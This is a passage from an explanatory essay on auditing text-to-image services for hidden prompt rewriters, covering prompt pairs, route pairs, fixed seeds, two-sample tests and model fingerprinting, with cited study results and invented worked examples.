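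The same kind of comparison is harder to interpret on a commercial service. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compared images of cars, laptops and six other everyday objects with and without a demographic word in the prompt, using five models that included OpenAI's GPT Image-1 and Google's Imagen 4. The added words changed the objects themselves, and the words for elderly people and women changed them most. But unless the researchers turned off Google's prompt rewriter, which is on by default, it may have caused some of the changes in Imagen's objects.

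### Why no set of pairs can prove rewriting

With R for the rewriter and G for the generator, as before, the user sees only the combined result:

P(y | x) = Σ R(r | x) × G(y | r).

Now imagine a second service with no rewriter. It sends x straight to a different generator, G*, which draws each kind of image exactly as often as the first service returns it:

G*(y | x) = P(y | x).

G* is a proper generator in the mathematical sense, because its chances for any prompt add up to 1. Summing over the kinds of image first and then over the revised prompts gives

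Σ_y G*(y | x) = Σ_r R(r | x) × Σ_y G(y | r) = Σ_r R(r | x) = 1.

The two services therefore have the same output distribution for every prompt that anyone could type, although one rewrites and the other doesn't.

Sending more prompts doesn't help. If each service handles requests separately, the chance that prompts x₁ to xₙ produce images y₁ to yₙ is P(y₁ | x₁) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ) for both services. This holds even if the auditor sees each image before choosing the next prompt. Any test for rewriting will therefore flag both services equally often. A test that flags the rewriting service 95% of the time will also wrongly flag the other service 95% of the time.

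Services don't always handle images separately. For example, images from a single Venice request share a revised prompt. But a generator could also set some details once for the batch. The proof still works if x stands for the whole series of requests and y for the whole series of images.

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved a similar result for websites in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*. They studied how outsiders can tell whether a company such as Google uses what it knows about a visitor to choose ads. Any test based only on inputs and outputs can wrongly report such hidden use, because another system could have produced the same outputs while ignoring the information. Their statistical solution is to assign visitor profiles at random and repeat the experiment many times, which makes a coincidental match very unlikely.

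That solution works because Tschantz and colleagues ask whether an input affects an output, as a hiring audit does. It doesn't work for detecting a rewriter, because G* has the same probabilities as the first service and so continues to match it however many images the auditor collects.

Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, explain that a tester can't distinguish the system under test from any other system that could have produced the same observations, even with infinitely many tests. Knowledge from outside the test can overcome this limit. For example, a tester who knows that a system always gives the same output for the same input can rule out every other output for that input after seeing one. For an image auditor, the most useful outside knowledge would be how the generator behaves without a rewriter.

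### How realistic is a generator that imitates a rewriter?

One can reasonably object that G* is only theoretical. The proof shows that such a generator is mathematically possible, without showing that any company would build one or know how to.

In 2026, however, two groups of researchers came fairly close, because they wanted the benefits of a rewriter without having to run one. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, found that using a large language model as a rewriter made each image take 64% longer. They had the rewriter improve a set of training prompts. Then they trained the generator's text encoder, the part that turns words into numbers, so that a plain prompt would guide the drawing as the improved prompt did, which removed the need for the rewriter after training.

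They scored each version by the share of a prompt's requirements that its images met.

| Type of prompt | Original generator | With the rewriter | Retrained, no rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs only more detail | 69.3% | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Content has to be inferred | 37.7% | 50.8% | 43.0% |

The retrained model matched the rewriter when the prompt only needed more detail, but it recovered 41% of the rewriter's benefit when it had to infer something, for instance that a cherry tree in winter has bare branches.

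Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PE-OPSD*, retrained the part of the model that draws the image instead. One copy of the generator received only the plain prompt and learned to imitate, step by step, a second copy that received the improved prompt. On the three main models they tested, the retrained version followed prompts better overall than the original generator did with the rewriter running.

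Neither model is an exact G*. Matching a rewriter's average score is much easier than producing every kind of image as often as a system with a rewriter would. But both models produce images like those from rewritten prompts while using the prompt exactly as typed, and a company would have an ordinary commercial reason to build something similar.

Fairness measures can also work inside the generator. *EquiSteer* (2026) describes a method that steers how the words of a prompt influence the image. When prompted for a female doctor, an older version of Stable Diffusion still drew a woman in 99% of images with this method, but in only 57% with another fairness method, Fair Diffusion. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar problem in a debiased generator, which balances men and women for "doctor" but often struggles to draw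 a male doctor on request.

These failures could help an auditor. A rewriter that acts only when the prompt leaves gender open wouldn't change "a photo of a female doctor", so nearly all the images should show women. If many don't, the service may have something like Fair Diffusion inside the generator. Even if nearly all do, the auditor can't rule out a method like EquiSteer's.

Built-in instructions are another possible cause. Some generators use a language model to read the prompt, and their developers give that model standing instructions. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that these instructions can lead the model to make assumptions about people's demographics, which may then affect the image. The images could look as if someone had added to the user's prompt, even though its wording was unchanged.

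### Weighing the explanations

The objection to G* therefore has some merit, but the auditor can still judge how likely it is that a service rewrites prompts, even if the audit can't prove it. That judgment depends on how well each explanation predicts the results and how plausible each explanation was before the audit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor initially assigns a 30% probability to the service having a rewriter, 60% to it having an ordinary generator with no rewriter, and 10% to it having a generator that behaves exactly as if there were a rewriter. The audit then finds a large difference between two prompts. Such a difference has a 90% probability under the first and third explanations and a 15% probability under the second.

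| Explanation | Before the audit | Chance of this result | Product | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 60% |
| Ordinary generator | 60% | 15% | 0.09 | 20% |
| Imitating generator | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 20% |

The last column shows each product divided by their total, 0.45. The audit is evidence for a rewriter because it doubles the probability of one. But a rewriter is still three times as likely as the imitating generator, as it was before the audit. If further pairs ruled out the ordinary generator, the probability of a rewriter would rise to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75% and stay there, however many more images the auditor collected.

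An auditor who thought there was only a 1% chance that an imitating generator existed could become about 97% confident that the service rewrites prompts. People can therefore agree on what every image shows and still disagree about whether rewriting occurs. Information about the company's product, such as a leaked instruction or a way to reach the same generator without the rewriter, would settle the disagreement.

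In practice, an alternative to a rewriter would rarely match its behavior exactly, so some pairs can reveal the difference. For example, prompts that require inference might have distinguished the model that Abdulrahman and colleagues trained from a rewriter. Such prompts would probably work less well on newer generators that plan an image before generating it.

Auditors of language models face a similar difficulty when they check whether a company secretly answers with a cheaper model than the one it sells. An honest company may choose settings and background instructions without documenting them, so an auditor who compares the service with only one configuration could mistake an innocent choice for cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore tests against a whole set of legitimate configurations. Similarly, "no rewriter" covers every generator that a company might reasonably have built, so ruling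 out one, such as a public version of Stable Diffusion, doesn't rule out the rest.

### Trigger pairs

In a trigger pair, the auditor tries to make the rewriter act on one prompt and not on the other, which requires guessing what triggers it. OpenAI gave outsiders a good starting point in 2022, when *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that would apply when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, "like 'firefighter'".

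Suppose that when a prompt describes a person but gives neither race nor gender, a service's rewriter adds one of each, choosing "female" half the time. Suppose also that the generator always draws the gender it is given, but draws mostly men when the text doesn't specify gender. The shares of women might then be as follows, again with invented numbers.

| Prompt | No rewriter | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
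| "a photo of a firefighter" | 10% | 50% |
| "a photo of an Asian firefighter" | 15% | 15% |
| "a photo of a firefighter at dusk" | 8% | 50% |

The first two prompts, the trigger pair, differ only in the word "Asian", which switches the rule off. The prompt without it gives 5 points fewer women than the other when there is no rewriter, but 35 points more when the rule is in place.

The auditor adds a word about race to one prompt in each pair, then compares the genders of the people in the images. Gender is informative because the assumed rule adds both traits or neither, so naming a race also stops the rewriter from adding a gender. Counting race would be useless, because any working generator will draw more Asian people when the prompt includes the word "Asian", whether or not the service rewrites prompts.

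This oddity of the rule strengthens the evidence, because the more arbitrary the trigger, the less likely a generator is to show the same pattern on its own. A generator trained to balance men and women would presumably do so for Asian firefighters too, since the prompt still doesn't give a gender. It is hard to see why naming a race would stop it, but a simple rule about missing words would have that effect.

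The auditor should also count how many of the "Asian firefighter" images show someone who appears to be Asian, to check that the added word worked. If few do, the auditor can't assume that the service responded to the word. Gaebler and colleagues made a similar check that language models recognized the race and gender they had tried to signal.

The design has two main weaknesses. The first is that the auditor may guess wrong about what triggers the rewriting. OpenAI's phrase "does not specify race or gender" could describe a rule that acts only when both are missing, or one that fills in whichever is missing. Under the second kind of rule, "an Asian firefighter" also gets a gender, so women appear in 50% of the images for both prompts and the pair doesn't reveal the rewriting. The auditor could try "a female firefighter" and count race instead, but the rule would add a race to both prompts.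 The auditor can stop such a rule from adding a gender only by specifying one, and counting gender can't reveal rewriting when the prompt already determines it.

The second weakness is that the added word may affect the generator directly. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of a prompt that described a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar, and gave a race only for the man. When the man was Asian, the generator tended to draw the woman as Asian too, but when he was African, it didn't tend to draw her as African. If a word about one person can change another person's race, "Asian" could also change how often a generator draws women as firefighters.

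A rewriter's mistakes may be more revealing than its intended effects. OpenAI reports that early versions of DALL·E 3's rewriting sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. An auditor could therefore request "a photo of a fire engine" and look for unrequested people of carefully varied backgrounds. A generator without a rewriter might also add firefighters, but it would be less likely to vary their race and gender so evenly.

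### Placebo pairs

To tell whether the difference in a trigger pair is unusually large for the service, the auditor can't rely on that pair alone and also needs a placebo pair, two prompts that the rewriter should handle the same way. For example, "A photo of a firefighter" and "a photo of a firefighter at dusk" both leave race and gender unspecified, so the assumed rule treats them alike. In the invented numbers, the shares of women for these two prompts differ by 2 points without a rewriter and are equal with one.

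The simplest placebo pair is the same prompt twice. Tschantz and colleagues describe an earlier study of Google's ads in which the researchers posed as one kind of visitor twice and as another kind once. The first two sets of ads showed how much the ads varied when the kind of visitor stayed the same, and the researchers compared the third set with that baseline. For an image service, repeating a prompt measures the randomness in the rewriter and the generator, but not the effect of adding a few harmless words, so the auditor also needs pairs like the one with "at dusk".

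Replacing one neutral wording with another can greatly change the images a model produces. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men in more than 90% of images for "a human being" and for "an individual", but women in 72.5% of images for "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly women with all four wordings tested, and the choice of wording made little difference.

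An auditor who used "an individual" and "someone" as a placebo pair for the OpenAI model would find a gap of more than 60 points. The gap could come from the generator or from a rewriter that interprets the two terms differently. Either way, the auditor would have to be suspicious of even a large difference in a trigger pair.

Other studies differ on how much wording affects the gender of the people shown. *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022) added irrelevant phrases to prompts about people in various professions, and the gender diversity of the images changed when it should have stayed the same. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), five ways of wording the same prompts had only slight effects on gender, which roughly balanced out. The effect of wording seems to depend heavily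 on the model and the words, so an auditor has to measure it on the service being audited.

A placebo can also fail because the auditor misunderstands the rewriter. Adding "at dusk" is neutral for a rule about race and gender, but it makes the prompt less vague. A rewriter that acts on vague prompts might expand the plain version and leave the other unchanged, which would make the intended placebo a trigger pair. The words could also affect the coding, since a dark image makes it harder to judge the race or gender of the person under the helmet.

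### Comparing a trigger pair with a placebo pair

Subtracting the placebo difference from the trigger difference removes the effect of adding words in general. With the invented numbers, this gives −5 − 2 = −7 points without a rewriter and 35 − 0 = 35 points with the rule.

When both pairs use the same plain prompt, this calculation is simpler than it looks:

(plain − Asian) − (plain − dusk) = dusk − Asian.

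The plain prompt cancels out, leaving a comparison between two longer prompts. This comparison is still useful because each prompt adds a detail, and only one of those details should switch the rule off. But the result is evidence of a rewriter only if, without one, "Asian" and "at dusk" would have changed the share of women in the generator's images by about the same amount.

Chakraborty and colleagues also subtracted one difference from another, but with better justification, because they made the same change, from "man" to "woman", in prompts with and without a job. The general effect of that change therefore cancelled out. The firefighter comparison uses two different additions. To measure how "Asian" affects the generator alone, the auditor would need a prompt that leaves gender open and does not trigger the rule even before the word is added. Under the assumed rule, only a prompt that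 already names a race would qualify.

The auditor also cannot infer a phrase's effect on one model from tests of other models. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), researchers added wording meant to make images of occupations more diverse. The share of women in DALL·E 3's images of CEOs and software engineers rose to 100%, while changes in the FLUX model were smaller and varied by occupation. Google's model drew more women as software engineers and athletes but fewer as nurses.

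A better approach is to test several additions of each kind. The auditor could ask for Asian, Black, white and Hispanic firefighters, and for firefighters at dusk, in the rain and beside a truck. Suppose every prompt that named a race produced 10% to 15% women, and every other prompt produced about 50%. Separate effects of individual words would be a poor explanation for this pattern, because the effects within each group would have to be similar by chance.

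If only "Asian" stood out, the word itself would be the more likely cause. Even the clean pattern wouldn't rule out a generator that balances gender only when the prompt doesn't mention race, though the auditor could reasonably consider that unlikely.

### Asking for writing in the picture

Besides looking for a rewriter's effects on the people in an image, an auditor can try to get the service to display the added words. For example, the auditor can submit the unfinished prompt "a photo of a firefighter holding a sign that says". If the rewriter adds "Black female" to the end, the generator may put those words on the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that users tried such prompts on DALL-E 2.

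To make this a pair, the auditor can send a second prompt that keeps the unfinished request for a sign but asks for "an Asian female firefighter". That prompt already states a race and gender, so the rule has nothing to add. If the service uses the rule, signs in the first set, but not the second, should sometimes name a race or gender that the user never typed. Without a rewriter, signs in either set should rarely name one that isn't in the prompt.

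A sign containing words that were not in the prompt can be much stronger evidence of rewriting than a shift in the share of women. Few things would make a generator write "BLACK FEMALE" on a firefighter's sign when the prompt mentions neither word, whereas many could make it draw more women. An ordinary generator might have a tiny chance of producing such a sign, perhaps well below the invented 15% in the earlier calculation. An imitating generator could still produce one in theory, but it would have to imitate the accidental display of words it never received.

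The auditor should count words in an image as evidence of rewriting only if they weren't in the prompt. Generators sometimes draw the prompt itself as text, so if the prompt included "firefighter", a sign with that word on it isn't evidence of rewriting. Abdulrahman and colleagues show an example in which the original model drew the prompt as text instead of drawing what it meant.

The result also depends on where the rewriter puts its additions. If it changes the request to "a photo of a Black female firefighter holding a sign that says", the prompt still doesn't specify the sign's wording, so the generator may put anything on it. A language model used as a rewriter may also complete the prompt with a sensible slogan, which hides whatever it added elsewhere. A sign without demographic words is therefore weak evidence that the service doesn't rewrite prompts.

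Unexpected writing in an image is probably also weaker evidence of prompt rewriting than it was in 2022. A researcher told New Scientist that year that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt. Current generators write legibly and can produce suitable wording for a sign without being given it, so an unexpected slogan is no longer surprising, although a sign that named a race and gender for no apparent reason still would be.

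### When a rewriter leaves no difference

A prompt pair can detect a rewriter only if the rewriter treats the two prompts differently. Suppose the service adds a gender to every prompt about a person that doesn't already give one, whether or not the prompt names a race. "A firefighter", "an Asian firefighter" and "a firefighter at dusk" will then all give 50% women. Comparing the first prompt with either of the others shows no difference, so the audit returns a false negative even though the service has changed every prompt.

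Many rewriters may work roughly like the one OpenAI describes in the DALL·E 3 system card, a language model tuned to turn relatively vague requests into more detailed prompts, "filling in interesting details" to make the image more compelling. If a service adds warm light and a dramatic sky to every short prompt, all the images of firefighters will have them. The auditor may notice that the pictures look similar, but a generator trained on dramatic photographs could produce the same style without any rewriting.

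A rule that acts only occasionally is also hard to find. If the assumed rule applied to one request in ten, the plain prompt would give 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14% women. That is almost the same as the 15% for "an Asian firefighter", so an auditor using the trigger pair would see little sign of the rule. Without the rule, the plain prompt would have given 10%, but the auditor cannot see that number.

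An audit has a better chance of detecting a rewriting rule if it uses a profession that the generator draws mostly as one gender. If the generator already draws women for half its firefighters, a rule that adds "female" half the time changes individual images but not the overall share of women. OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 tended by default to draw people who appeared white, female and young, so a rule that balanced gender could reduce the number of women, and an auditor who looked only for an increase would miss it.

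An auditor can conclude much less from finding no difference than from finding a large one. Torabi Dashti and Basin argue that tests can show that a system does something but never that it doesn't, even if the tester could run infinitely many of them. An auditor who finds no difference can conclude only that the service didn't treat these particular prompts very differently. To detect a rewriter that treats all prompts alike, the auditor has to compare the service's images with images that the same generator makes from the prompt as typed.

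## Comparing a service with and without its rewriter

In a route pair, the auditor sends the same prompt to the same generator by two routes, only one of which passes through the rewriter. Because the auditor's wording is the same on both routes, it can't explain a difference between the images, whereas in a prompt pair the different wording could.

Write P_on(y | x) for the chance of getting an image of kind y on the route with the rewriter, and P_off(y | x) for the chance on the route around it. With R for the rewriter and G for the generator, as before,

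P_on(y | x) = Σ R(r | x) × G(y | r)

P_off(y | x) = G(y | x).

If a prompt produces a different distribution of images with the rewriter than without it, the rewriter must sometimes change the prompt. A generator that merely imitates a rewriter can no longer be mistaken for one, because it would produce the same distribution of images in both cases.

This reasoning assumes that the two routes differ only in the rewriter, which a comparison of prompt pairs doesn't require. If the company runs an imitating generator on one route and an ordinary one on the other, the images will differ even without any rewriting. Most of the work in such an audit therefore goes into checking for other differences between the routes.

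A route pair can also show how often a service rewrites, at a minimum. Let P_on and P_off now stand for the shares of women on the two routes, q for the share of requests in which the rewriter changes the prompt, and m for the share of women in the images from those changed prompts. Then

P_on = (1 − q) × P_off + q × m.

Since m can't be more than 1, a rise in the share of women means that

q ≥ (P_on − P_off) / (1 − P_off).

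In the earlier doctor example, the generator drew 20% women by itself and 44% with the rewriter, so q is at least 0.24 / 0.80 = 30%, which is exactly how often the rewriter added "female". For the firefighters, whose share of women rose from 10% to 50%, the formula gives at least 44%. The rule actually changed every prompt, but the figure is lower because the rule added "male" as often as "female". Still, the route pair detects the rule even if the rule treats every firefighter prompt alike, which prompt pairs miss.

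### Switching the rewriter off

The simplest comparison uses a setting that turns the rewriter off. Alibaba has one called prompt_extend for several of its image and video models. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Pixel is All You Need*, a study of whether image generators can reason about text in a picture.

They gave each model a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box, plus a fixed instruction to complete the task. The six kinds of task ranged from copying a string of random characters to arithmetic and general knowledge. The researchers ran each card with the rewriter off and with it on, keeping the picture, instruction, seed and model the same. Repeating a request reproduced the image to within 0.55 grey levels, a difference too small to see. Another AI model then transcribed whatever was in the answer box, without seeing the question or the correct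 answer.

| Model | All tasks, rewriter off | All tasks, rewriter on | Copying, on | Arithmetic, on | Facts, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | 0% | 91.7% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Wan2.6-Image | 0% | 81.7% | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Wan 3.0 (video, last frame) | 0% | 83.3% | 90% | 70% | 90% |

With the rewriter off, the two image models left the box empty on every card, and Wan 3.0 left it empty or filled it with scribbles. Judging by the percentages, each task probably had only about ten cards, so the scores for single tasks are rough. But a rise from no correct answers to more than 80% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

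The rewriter probably worked out the answer and put it in the revised prompt. Chu and colleagues couldn't edit the revised prompts inside Alibaba's services, but they could edit those of several open models. When they deleted only the answer from the revised prompt, Qwen-Image-2.1 fell from 86.0% to 0%, and every other generator they tested this way also fell to 0%.

This suggests that a good prompt for a route pair contains a question the generator can't answer alone. The resulting difference can be so large that a few dozen images are enough to detect it. An auditor who counts women instead may have to tell 14% from 10%, which takes many images.

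A switch that turns off rewriting exists only where a company has disclosed the rewriting, so it is more useful for checking the audit method than for finding undisclosed rewriting. It also turns off only the rewriter that the company describes. If a second, undisclosed rewriter acted on both routes, the comparison could miss its effect. For example, an auditor who turned off Google's prompt enhancement for Imagen but wrote in Hindi might still have had the prompt translated on both routes.

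According to Chu and colleagues, a language model is always active in three leading services, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Nano-Banana-2.1, so the researchers could not test them without it. These services scored 98.0%, 94.1% and 92.0%, respectively. The researchers think a language model supplied the answers here too, partly because OpenAI documents its prompt revision and Google says that Gemini image models think before drawing.

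A high score doesn't show that a rewriter changed the prompt, because a model can also score well by reasoning in text before it draws. SenseNova, a model that handles both text and images, scored 96.0% with such reasoning and 18.7% without it. When its reasoning contained the right answer, it drew that answer on 287 of 290 cards. This reasoning happens inside the model, so it counts as planning rather than rewriting, but an outsider can't tell the two apart.

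### When the "off" route still rewrites

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that shows what happens when the switch is imperfect. Researchers from Berkeley, MIT and other institutions ran it in December 2023. They asked people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts, with at least ten attempts each and a bonus for the closest matches. The analysis covered 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts.

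The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting by GPT-4, or DALL-E 3 with the rewriting suppressed. None of the participants knew that a language model might change their prompt. To measure success, the researchers generated ten images from each prompt and compared them with the target using CLIP, a neural network that scores how alike two images are.

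People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. With rewriting, the advantage was only 0.0069. Rewriting therefore removed 58% of the newer model's advantage (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed what the person had asked for. The task put rewriting at an unusual disadvantage, because extra detail is a fault when the aim is to copy a particular picture. Extra detail might be welcome in other tasks, such as making a picture for a birthday card.

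The experiment is good evidence that rewriting changed the results, but it doesn't cleanly compare the service with and without its rewriter. OpenAI's service for developers passed every DALL-E 3 prompt to GPT-4 by default. The researchers could only add a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged, and GPT-4 still rewrote some prompts.

Rewriting on the "off" route usually makes the gap smaller. Suppose the rewriter in the doctor example still added "female" to 10% of requests when it was meant to be off. The share of women on the off route would then be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 100% = 28% instead of 20%, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 16. The true effect in the DALL-E 3 experiment may therefore have been larger than the researchers measured.

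The two groups also wrote their own prompts. Someone whose prompts kept producing unwanted details may have changed how they wrote, so the comparison mixes the rewriter's effect on images with its effect on how people write prompts. An auditor could separate the two effects by running one group's prompts both with and without the rewriter.

Jahani and colleagues used a similar method to compare DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, sending prompts written for each model to the other without rewriting. About half of the newer model's advantage remained when the prompts stayed the same, and the rest came from people writing prompts that suited it better. They regenerated all the images in the same period, several weeks after the experiment, so that a model update in the meantime couldn't affect the comparison. A route-pair audit should also generate all its images in the same period, ideally alternating between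 the routes.

### Other ways around a rewriter

If a service has no switch for turning off its rewriter, an auditor may be able to compare two routes to the same company's models instead. The auditor could send the same prompt through a chat app, where a language model handles the request, and through the company's developer API.

An API that seems to bypass the rewriter may also rewrite prompts, as OpenAI's did for DALL-E 3. The app and the API may also differ in their generator versions, default sizes and quality settings, or filters. In the app, earlier messages and stored information about the user may affect the request too. The auditor can start a new conversation and match the settings the company exposes, but can't see the hidden settings.

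Where the company returns revised prompts, the auditor can check whether both routes use the same generator by resending the first route's revised prompts through the second. In the doctor example, the auditor would send "a doctor" 70 times and "a female doctor" 30 times, which should again produce about 44% women. If the result is 60%, something besides the disclosed text must differ between the routes.

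When rewriting is undisclosed, the auditor doesn't have the revised prompts. A weaker check is to send both routes a prompt that leaves a rewriter little to add, such as a long description of one person in one place. If the images still differ a lot, the routes probably differ in some way besides rewriting. But a rewriter that expands even such detailed prompts would give the same result.

An auditor who runs the generator independently has much more control and doesn't need a company to provide a way around the rewriter. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. The auditor can send the typed prompt straight to the generator and compare the images with those from a service that says it uses the same model.

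This comparison assumes that the service runs the published model with the same settings as the auditor. The service may have trained the model further, stored its weights at lower precision to save money, or chosen a different number of sampling steps, and any of these could change the images. The auditor can try a range of reasonable settings, and should suspect a rewriter only if none of them produces images like the service's.

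An auditor can **compare a service before and after a change** when a company announces a new feature or users notice that the images have changed. The old version serves as the service without the rewriter. But the auditor can't send the old version more prompts, so someone must have saved enough images before the change, along with the exact prompts and settings.

Companies also often change several things in one update. If a company releases a new generator and a new rewriter on the same day, a before-and-after comparison alone can't separate their effects. Adding prompts that the suspected rewriter should ignore, such as requests for teapots, can help. If images of teapots changed as much as images of firefighters, a general update is a better explanation than a rule about people. If only the images of firefighters changed, a rewriter is more likely, though new training aimed at pictures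 of people could have the same effect.

### Testing whether two sources give the same outputs

Researchers have studied the same problem in language models. Many companies host open models such as Meta's Llama and charge developers to use them. A host might alter the model to save money without telling anyone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as a two-sample problem, a standard problem in statistics. The task is to determine whether a set of outputs from the published model and a set from the host could have come from the same distribution.

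The test uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar outputs are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. On average, outputs should be as similar across the sets as within them if both sets come from the same source, and less similar across them if the sources differ.

Let y and y′ be outputs from the first source, P, and z and z′ outputs from the second, Q. Let k be a score for how similar two outputs are, and E an average over many outputs. For a single prompt, the discrepancy is

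MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)].

If the average similarity is 0.8 both within each set and across the sets, the discrepancy is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0. If the average across the sets is only 0.7, the discrepancy is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.2. With several prompts, the test compares only outputs from the same prompt, then averages the results.

Even two sets of outputs from one source will differ a little by chance. To estimate how much, the auditor can pool all the outputs, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the discrepancy, repeating this many times. If the original discrepancy is larger than nearly all of those from the random splits, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that both sets came from one source.

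Gao, Liang and Guestrin scored the similarity of two text outputs by counting the positions at which both had the same token, a word or piece of a word. They tried the test on models they had altered, either by storing the models' numbers less precisely or by adding a watermark to the text. With about 10 outputs for each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77.4%.

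In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints offering four Llama models. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by more than the outputs of a different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. An auditor of an image service therefore can't assume that a host runs an open model exactly as its developer released it.

No one appears to have published the same test for image services, but the formula doesn't require text. The auditor could use a score for how similar two pictures are, such as the one from CLIP. Counting women is also a special case. If k is 1 when both images show a woman and 0 otherwise, then

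MMD = P_on² + P_off² − 2 × P_on × P_off = (P_on − P_off)².

For the doctors, that is 0.24², or about 0.058. This score measures only gender, so it would not detect a rewriter that only added warm light. A broader score could detect the light, but might also pick up differences in image compression or visual style unrelated to the prompt. With either score, the test can show only that the two routes give different images. Attributing that result to a rewriter still requires ruling out other differences between the routes.

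### Identifying the generator

Several researchers have developed tests to identify which image model a service is running. An auditor could use these tests to check that the service uses the same generator with and without its rewriter, if the rewriter doesn't interfere with them.

*VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to detect resellers that advertise an expensive model but secretly run a cheap one. The method searches for a few odd characters that, when added to an ordinary prompt, make one particular model draw something quite different, while other models still draw what the prompt describes. One such ending, added to "A photo of a cat", made the target model draw an excavator. The test was right more than 90% of the time on each of four models, including DALL-E 3. It also indicated that a reseller called One-API was providing the real DALL-E 3.

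Guo and colleagues didn't test the effect of a rewriter. A rewriter that tidied up the prompt would presumably remove the odd characters. The service would then draw a cat, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it was using another model. The result for DALL-E 3 doesn't disprove this. The researchers searched for the characters through OpenAI's API, which rewrote prompts by default, so they may have found an ending that worked on the rewriter and generator together. A reseller that passed requests to OpenAI would also have used both.

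In at least one experiment, another method still worked when prompts were rewritten. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which a model produces almost the same image whatever the seed. This often happens when the model has memorized a training image. The prompts that cause it differ between models, so a set of them works as a fingerprint. The auditor needs only 16 images, four from each of four prompts, to check whether images from the same prompt are unusually alike.

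The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model, to measure how likely such similar images would be if the prompts were ordinary. They did this with the original prompts and after several kinds of interference.

| Interference | Chance of such similar images |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| GPT rewrites the prompt | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Random tokens added to the prompt | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Changes to how the generator starts drawing (two methods) | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

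All of these values are well below the researchers' threshold of 10⁻⁴, so the model remained identifiable even though rewriting weakened the match. The evidence comes from only one old model, for which other researchers had already published prompts with memorized images. An auditor of a closed model would first have to find suitable prompts.

A fingerprint match also can't rule out a modified version of the expected model, though it can rule out an unrelated one. The fingerprint still matched three models that developers had made by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 further. A company could have trained its version to draw more women, so its images of doctors might differ even though the fingerprint matched and no rewriter was involved. The VerifyPrompt method is better at detecting further training, and it distinguished a further-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 from the original in 73% to 93%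 of tests, but a rewriter would probably spoil its results.

### Repeating a request with a fixed seed

A working seed lets an auditor learn much more from each image. If repeating a request with the same seed gives a different picture, either the text reaching the model has changed or something else in the service is random.

Google's Imagen offered a seed for repeating images, which required switching off the watermark. According to *Generate images*, a copy of Google's technical reference on another website, the seed also doesn't work when prompt enhancement is on, because the rewriter writes a new prompt, which gives a different image.

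An auditor can use this by repeating one request several times on each route, with the same seed throughout.

| Repeats with rewriting off | Repeats with rewriting on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same image | Different images | A random rewriter, or other randomness on that route |
| Same image | One image every time, but not the one from the off route | A rewriter that always returns the same text, or another fixed difference |
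| Same image | Same image as on the off route | The prompt reached the generator unchanged |
| Different images | Different images | The seed doesn't control everything, so the test is inconclusive |

The pattern of repeats can also show what kind of rewriter the service uses. If each revised prompt gives its own picture, the chance that two repeats match is Σ R(r | x)². For a rule that adds "female" to 30% of requests, this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. In 100 repeats, the auditor would see only two pictures, one about 70 times and the other about 30 times. Those shares estimate R, which an outsider normally can't measure. A language model that writes a new paragraph each time, as Google's did for the raccoon, would give a different picture on almost every attempt.

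When the seed works on both routes, the auditor can also compare the routes one request at a time. The two images should match whenever the rewriter did not change the prompt. With the rule that adds "female", about 30% of the image pairs would differ, and that share would give the auditor a direct estimate of q instead of a minimum.

An auditor can't expect "the same image" to match pixel for pixel, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests a server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model received the same input 1,000 times, on a setting meant to remove randomness, and gave 80 different outputs. Alibaba's image models varied much less in the toggle experiment. But in a generator that builds a picture from a long series of choices, a tiny rounding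 difference might change an early choice and, with it, the whole image. The auditor should measure how much images vary with the rewriter off before drawing any conclusion from variation with it on.

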